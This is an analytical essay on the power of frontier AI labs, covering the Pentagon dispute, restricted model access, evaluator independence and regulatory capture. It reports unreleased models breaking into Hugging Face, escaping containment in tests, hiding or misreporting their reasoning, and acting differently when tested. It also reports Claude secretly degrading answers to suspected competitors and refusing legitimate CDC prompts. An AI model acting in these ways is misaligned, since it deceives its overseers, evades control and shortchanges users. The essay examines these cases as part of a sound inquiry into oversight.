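She found that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", and she blames the cost of AI, which keeps companies raising money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion.

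A July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute gives her some support. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, and graded none of them above C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Meta never had a nonprofit or a trust to protect a safety mission.

But the word "any" makes the claim easy to refute. Anthropic lost Pentagon business by refusing terms it objected to, and OpenAI's safety committee twice requested a model delay and got it. Lévesque could reply that these decisions also protected the companies' reputations and so helped their finances in the long run. But if every costly act of restraint counts as good business, no behavior could disprove the claim.

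Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal structure from everything else that differs among them. Google can pay for DeepMind out of its advertising profits, while Anthropic had to raise money from outsiders, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without its trust. OpenAI changed its structure during the same years that AI became a huge business, so it is hard to tell which change mattered by comparing the company before and after.

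AI Now's announcement of the report makes a more cautious claim. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, writes that "corporate structure alone does not force" companies to live up to their missions. The evidence supports this claim well, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote important promises and no legal body stopped them. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need a list of the times safety and money conflicted at each company, including those it settled in private.

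## The power that labs founded on safety now hold

A broken promise matters more when the company that broke it has more power. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have several kinds of power, and a company could have one of them without the others.

### Money

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, beating the $75 billion record that Musk's SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is nearly 600 times the $137 million in cash that donors gave OpenAI. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from investors.

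A company with Anthropic's valuation can pay researchers in shares, order chips years ahead and hire lobbyists, and few other developers can keep up. Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no say in these decisions. The valuation is investors' guess about future profits rather than money the company can spend, and it is far larger than Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some individuals have also become very rich. Brockman acknowledged at the Musk trial that his stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $20 billion, Axios reports.

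### Models that only the labs can use

Both companies also have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were also unreleased.

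A lead like this is valuable mainly because the company can use the model in its own business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and speeds up the development of the next model. If a company doesn't release its best model, only that company gets this help, and its lead may grow. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because they can test only the models they can use.

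The same people told Mills that the strongest models are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. A company that can't be sure what its own model is doing has less power than it appears to.

### Deciding who gets access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to supply its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity instead of offering it to everyone. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so a limited release gives defenders a head start.

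Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use its Mythos model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It later gave government partners access and helped secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. By then the Trump administration had officially labeled Anthropic a threat to national security. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model anyway.

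The safety case for Glasswing is good, but the project left Anthropic to decide who counted as a defender. Suppose two companies run hospital record systems and only one gets the model. That company can fix its flaws months before the other, whose patients are just as exposed and had no say in the decision. Anthropic has also made more openly political choices about access. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This was a real sacrifice, but it also meant that a private company had imposed something like an export control on its own.

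Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects to this way of deciding. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that let Claude silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski faulted the company because "they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

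Secretly worsening answers is much harder to defend than Glasswing, since users can't contest a restriction they don't know about, and this one protected Anthropic's business at least as clearly as it protected the public. Konwinski's general objection is harder to act on, because someone has to decide whether to release a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems. He proposes a research commons, paid for with public and charitable money, where independent scientists could work on frontier models. It would let more people check the labs' claims about danger, but it wouldn't settle who decides on releases.

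### Rules for a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies write the rules that the most popular models follow. Anthropic applies its rules to the public version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requiring users to agree to a usage policy.

In 2025 these rules hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, when the ordinary commercial Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. This seems to have been unintentional, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem. But a graduate student with the same problem would probably have had to accept the refusals.

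An AI company can change overnight what its model will discuss, for every user at once, without the public debate a legislature must hold over a new rule. Anthropic publishes the general principles in Claude's constitution, but not every decision that follows from them. Small tendencies in a model's answers may matter more than refusals. If a chatbot leaned slightly to one side whenever people asked about an election, an individual user would probably not notice.

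### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

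In the fall of 2025, the department asked to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said today's models weren't reliable enough.

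The department had said publicly that it intended neither use, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic answered that the latest contract wording would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will". If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed about who would decide how the military used Claude, but very little about what those uses should be in the near future.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

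Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work. He cited a law that Congress had written to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

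Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI disclosed that the contract let the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", but Altman said it also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI announced changes after the backlash and said that defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

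OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update, so the company says it can check for itself whether the military crosses its red lines. Anthropic had only its contract to rely on, because it couldn't see what the military did with Claude or enforce its restrictions technically. OpenAI may therefore have accepted weaker wording but gained more practical control, provided its contract lets it act on what it finds.

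Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it. She noted that the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his undersecretaries, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

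A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down and make a military operation fail. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

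### A refusal or a veto?

Anthropic's supporters can say that the company stayed true to its founding purpose by keeping the two limits. It told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It kept the limits while the president was threatening it and a competitor was ready to take its place.

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His best evidence comes from Michael, who declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. People who distrust Hegseth may still dislike the idea of a commander phoning a software company during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage terms, and the company could not change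 or shut down a model once the military had it.

Which reading is right depends largely on whether the Pentagon could get a similar model elsewhere. It could, so Anthropic's refusal caused the government some delay and inconvenience but didn't change military policy. If Claude had been the only model good enough, the same two clauses would have bound a democracy's armed forces until Anthropic changed its mind. The Pentagon was closer to that position than it liked. Michael complained that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for classified AI (Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026)), and by June it was only about two-thirds of the way through moving off Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic had offered to help with the move instead of using this leverage, but a company with different leaders might have used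 it.

The founders' fear of concentrated power doesn't clearly favor either side. A government that can watch all its citizens with AI is also a concentration of power, and refusing to help it do so doesn't give Anthropic the ability to watch anyone. On the other hand, voters can remove a government, and repairing surveillance law is Congress's job. Anthropic, which nobody had elected, was filling a gap that Congress had left.

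### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders began arguing in public about a larger transfer of power, from humans to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted Amodei saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.

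The argument for this usually starts with self-driving cars. Once they clearly kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and the same might become true of medicine or disaster planning. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, replied that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

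Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but was open to letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. One of them supports him, since he had said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

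Axios relied on unnamed insiders, so nobody can tell how common the view is at Anthropic, and the executives who attacked it compete with the company. But Amodei's distinction is unclear in some cases. An AI that decides which patient gets the last intensive care bed is doing a task and also governing in a small way. Whoever trains the system has a lot of influence over how it chooses. If many hospitals and public offices left such choices to Claude, Anthropic's constitution would start to work like law, whether or not anyone at Anthropic wanted that. The same would be true of OpenAI or Meta if people relied on their models instead.

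### What limits this power

Competition is the main limit on what a single lab can do. OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon almost at once, and Google later agreed to let the department use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", as Axios confirmed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models are roughly level, so a customer who dislikes one company's rules can switch to the other. Switching doesn't help if every lab has the same rule. In the Pentagon case, competitors accepted terms that Anthropic thought dangerous, which denied Anthropic a private veto but also made its restraint less effective.

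Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best public models, and the strongest of them are Chinese. Their developers can't take back downloaded copies or secretly make them worse. Open models also limit how long a lab can keep a capability to itself. If they trail by six months, for example, a program like Glasswing can give defenders about six months to repair their software, but not a lasting monopoly on the capability. Open models are further behind the labs' unreleased systems, and nobody outside the labs can measure by how much.

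Governments can do much more to a lab than competitors can, as Anthropic found out in a single afternoon. But in April, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos. A government that wants a lab's next model has a reason to treat the lab leniently. Officials can also misuse their power over a lab. Lin found that they had used it to punish criticism, and Anthropic needed a court's protection.

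### Withholding or hoarding

Suppose one lab has a model that could help someone design a deadly virus, and keeps it on its own servers for that reason. Another lab has an equally capable but fairly harmless model and keeps it private to get ahead of its competitors. Both announce that their model is too dangerous to release. Outsiders can't test either model, so they can't tell the two labs apart.

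Anthropic and OpenAI may soon have to make such announcements often. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety, which would presumably mean releasing models too early. But holding a model back can also be profitable if the company sells the discoveries it makes using the model.

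An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which suggests checking a lab's warnings against its own use of the model. If a lab says that a model might escape its control, its staff shouldn't use it freely either. A lab that keeps the model from the public while its engineers use it to build the next one either has another reason for withholding it or doesn't quite believe the warning. This test is weaker when the stated danger is misuse by criminals, because a lab could honestly trust its employees with a model it wouldn't sell to strangers. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model for capabilities research counts a little in its favor.

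It would also help to know whether independent testers have confirmed the danger and whether the lab said in advance what had to happen before a release. If it promised to release a model once the most widely used software was repaired, everyone could see whether it did. The early-access list would help too, because a lab worried about security should include competitors and critics whose systems are at risk, while one mainly protecting its market would favor its best customers.

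Glasswing does fairly well by these standards. Anthropic announced it openly, other people can check whether a software flaw is real, and its users included agencies of a government that Anthropic was suing. The policy of secretly worsening answers does badly, although Anthropic could say that it didn't want careless developers copying Claude. The public knows too little to judge the stronger models that both companies now keep internal. Each company could start by publishing what its own staff may use them for.

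## Evaluators, funders and watchdogs that depend on the labs

The public can't test the labs' strongest models, so it relies on outside evaluators to test models and check companies' safety claims. The evaluators can do little of this unless the labs cooperate. Some of the largest donors to AI safety also own part of Anthropic.

### What an evaluator needs from a lab

An evaluator depends on the labs for model access, information, skilled staff and often money. Each of these dependencies can make its judgments more lenient, even if everyone involved is honest.

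Only the lab can give outsiders access to its unreleased model. Suppose a nonprofit gets ten days with a new model and finds behavior that worries it, though the evidence is mixed. It could defensibly call the result "a serious warning" or "worth further study". Because it hopes to test the next model in three months, it may well choose the milder phrase, even without a threat from the lab.

The lab also chooses which records to share, and an evaluator often can't tell what is missing. An evaluator who reviews the lab's own report starts from the lab's questions and can easily overlook one the lab never asked.

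Skilled staff are scarce because people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them. Barkett and colleagues argue that this expertise is concentrated in the labs, and that outsiders fall further behind every year. Evaluators hire from the labs and lose staff to them. Former colleagues tend to believe each other's explanations, and someone who might want a job at a lab has a reason not to make enemies there.

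Money is the most obvious problem. A lab that pays for an evaluation can hire someone else next time.

### How the rating agencies went wrong

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers.

In the 2000s banks bought thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers, with losses falling on the bottom layer first. If a pool held $100 million of loans and the top layer had first claim on $80 million, the top layer's owners lost nothing until losses passed $20 million. The rating agencies gave many top layers AAA, their highest grade. Banks then pooled lower layers from many deals, divided them in the same way, and got AAA for much of the result. The agencies had assumed that the loans wouldn't go bad together, but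 they did when house prices fell across the country.

A few banks arranged most of these deals. They could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The agencies mostly accepted the banks' data without checking the loans. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. S&P and Moody's later paid more than $2 billion between them to settle government claims.

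Many analysts probably believed their grades, since their models relied on years of rising house prices. Better evidence that payment affects grades comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging borrowers about four years before S&P did. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher while only Moody's charged borrowers. When S&P began charging them too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

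The evidence about staff is more mixed. One study found that analysts who left to work for a company they covered had rated it too generously beforehand. Another found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of a better job can also encourage good work.

Investors found out that the credit ratings were wrong when borrowers stopped paying, but a mistaken judgment that an AI model is safe might go unnoticed for years, or until something terrible happens.

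### METR inside Anthropic

METR avoids the agencies' best-known mistake by taking no funding from AI companies and refusing donations from employees of frontier labs. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these tokens would be worth millions of dollars if METR sold them. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, though, so they matter mainly as another form of access.

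METR has also been willing to criticize. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

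The October review covered the risk from misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

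Anthropic could have vetoed this METR review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for not blocking a harsh review, but reviewers may write more cautiously when a company has a veto, even if the company never uses it.

The terms improved on October 15, when Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

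Anthropic used that kind of power heavily in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same one.

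Even so, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read, where it called a more than twofold speedup plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

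Gyges had concluded in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, some of whom work from the same research center as METR. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

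The October and November reviews answer part of this, because METR criticized Anthropic and disclosed how much the company had redacted. But in May, October and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and they may be right. A harder test of METR's independence will come when METR thinks a profitable model is too dangerous, and even then it could only publish its view.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing on her own behalf, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on experts' opaque judgment. Researchers can't find mistakes in evidence they can't see. This problem would remain even if nobody doubted METR's independence.

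### A math test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, released a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. It consisted of hundreds of very hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

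Some of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract barred it from disclosing the funding until around when o3 was announced, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers. But a benchmark is useful because people trust the score, and OpenAI's competitors had no way to check whether it had kept its promise.

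In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, got about 10%, and published the result even though it embarrassed its client, OpenAI. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different set of problems.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists its paid work, including two more FrontierMath contracts with OpenAI in 2026. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It also invests some of its money in AI and chip stocks, reasoning that gains would let it do more when its work matters most. Owning these shares probably has a tiny effect on any one estimate, but Epoch tells the public how fast AI is improving, and it would be easier to trust if it didn't own them.

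### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Epoch's list of donors also shows how few funders pay for this kind of work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 95% of the total from donations whose amounts Epoch lists.

Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and one of the five people Altman suggested in 2015 to govern AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early in Anthropic, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both Epoch and METR.

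Coefficient also has personal ties to the labs and to METR. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board when Coefficient gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several METR employees also used to work at Coefficient. Gyges suspects that $10 million METR received through a program at RAND, which Coefficient had funded, was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

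None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding. Moskovitz was funding AI safety research years before Anthropic existed, so his shares can't explain his interest in the field. But owning the shares can create a conflict even for someone who cares only about safety. Suppose a foundation has $4 billion, half of it in Anthropic stock, and a campaign for a strict new law asks it for a grant. If the law would cut the share price by 10%, the foundation would lose $200 million it had planned to spend on safety research, so an honest grant officer could reject the campaign for the sake of safety.

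The foundation could avoid this by selling its shares, which is easier now that they trade publicly. But the public offering also means that much more of the money for AI safety may soon come from Anthropic. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months of 2026. At the offering price, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund alone held about a thousand times that amount, not counting the founders' pledges or other employees' donations.

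METR's refusal to take lab employees' money will then put it at a greater disadvantage, since groups that accept the money can pay higher salaries. METR has other donors, including the Pew and Packard foundations, so it may be able to keep this rule. A small group that studies Anthropic's mistakes might struggle to find a large donor who cares about AI safety and owns no Anthropic shares.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. That rule would do little to reduce dependence on the labs if it covered evaluators' shares but not their donors'.

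### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Labs can also pressure organizations that don't depend on them. In 2025 OpenAI used its right to seek evidence in Musk's lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Many of them had opposed its restructuring.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought his subpoena while he and his wife were having dinner. It asked for private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI wanted records of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

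Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Musk was fighting the restructuring for his own financial benefit, and that several groups had then started opposing it too. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were working with Musk. Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit.

The question about funding was fair, because a competitor secretly paying for a public campaign would have mattered to the court and the attorneys general. Calvin and Johnston said that Musk didn't fund them. The requests for messages about a state bill are much harder to defend, since the bill was unrelated to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

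OpenAI may have wanted only information, but a subpoena costs a large company almost nothing and can take up weeks of a small nonprofit's time. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Other small groups might avoid criticizing OpenAI as a result.

A year later, Calvin criticized Anthropic over a draft bill it had shared with Congress, and Amodei handled him very differently than OpenAI had. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long reply. Amodei thanked Calvin, admitted some mistakes and wrote that a company of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost every day. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic wasn't in a lawsuit with Encode's allies.

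### Watchdogs with power of their own

METR helped invent the safety frameworks that most frontier labs now have. It reviews Anthropic's reports under one of these frameworks, has testified to the US Senate about AI incidents, and advises the European Union's AI Office under a paid contract. So a few dozen people have helped design the rules, judge whether a company's evidence meets them, and tell governments what they found. The White House's new requirement for outside auditors will probably make METR more influential, because few other organizations can do the work.

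The same people also move between these organizations. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He was one of Anthropic's first trustees, led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He may well have been the best candidate each time, but when a small group of friends and former colleagues fills most of these posts, its members are likely to share blind spots. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken will find it hard to get a grant or a job in the field.

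Defenders of these ties reply that hardly anyone without them has the necessary skills. An evaluator who has never worked with frontier models may not notice that a model is behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested. If METR could hire only people with no friends at any lab, it would probably miss more problems than it now excuses because of its ties.

The alternative to an imperfect check is often no check. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external stress test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even the top of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at 28%.

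The scarcity of people who know how to train models explains why evaluators come from the labs better than it explains why so few donors pay them, since a foundation doesn't need that expertise. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that lasting funding from outside the industry would help independent monitoring more than anything else. They also found that outsiders can do some monitoring without a lab's permission, for example by collecting chatbot conversations that users post online. But companies hold many of the most revealing records, such as logs of what their models do.

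## Standards bodies, government institutes and the companies they oversee

METR can only publish its opinion of a model, whereas governments can write binding rules. Governments leave part of that work to standards committees and industry groups. All of these bodies need information and staff from the companies they oversee, and economists have argued for half a century about how often this leads to regulatory capture.

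### How an industry gets the regulator it wants

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Readers have linked his article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase.

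Stigler's argument starts with the state's power to force people to do things, which companies lack. An industry with political influence could use it to get cash, but new firms would then enter and share the money. It does better if the state keeps new firms out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, hadn't allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Industries also use the state against other industries. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

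Later scholars have described how companies win officials over. Suppose an official has to decide whether a lab's safety test is good enough. She may approve it because she hopes to work for the lab one day, or because only the lab has the data that would show what is wrong with the test. Or she may have spent years at the same conferences as the lab's staff and sincerely share their view of what a good test looks like. The last case is the hardest to detect because nobody has bribed or deceived her.

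It is also easy to see capture where there is none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would favor the railroads more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that the letter, which scholars have long quoted as proof of early capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted. They compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would make the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him.

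The two editors' standard for proving capture requires showing that regulators abandoned the public interest and that they did so at the industry's urging. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard "exceptionally demanding" and says the editors admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy.

In the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where rules still help the public but less than they could, from strong capture, where the rules do more harm than good. They suspect strong capture is much rarer. Abolishing a weakly captured AI safety regulator would leave the public worse off.

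An overseer can also become dangerous without serving the companies. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years and kept files on politicians, some of whom were afraid to dismiss him. The people he investigated hadn't captured him, and the usual remedies for capture, such as secure funding and distance from industry, would have made him even harder to control. A powerful AI regulator would need limits on its own power as well as protection from the labs.

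### What researchers have measured

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how AI companies influence American policy. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies might influence policy and said which mattered most.

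| Route | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important route at the time. Companies seemed to gain more by shaping what officials knew and talked about than by paying them.

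Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one example of agenda-setting. An expert complained that announcements of this kind "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Anthropic's founders had hoped for this influence when they argued that a careful lab could shape the rules for everyone. Whether it counts as capture depends on whether the resulting rules are good, and the experts named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve.

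Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues interviewed a small group, not chosen at random, when no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The interviews record impressions and can't show whether any of the routes of influence changed a decision.

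In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection shared among researchers, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common kinds outside public messaging involved ignoring existing laws or stretching their meaning.

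These numbers reflect what journalists report more than how often regulators give in. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3% of the Reuters reports, so the result depends heavily on which articles are counted. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later discussed their differences and agreed on a final list.

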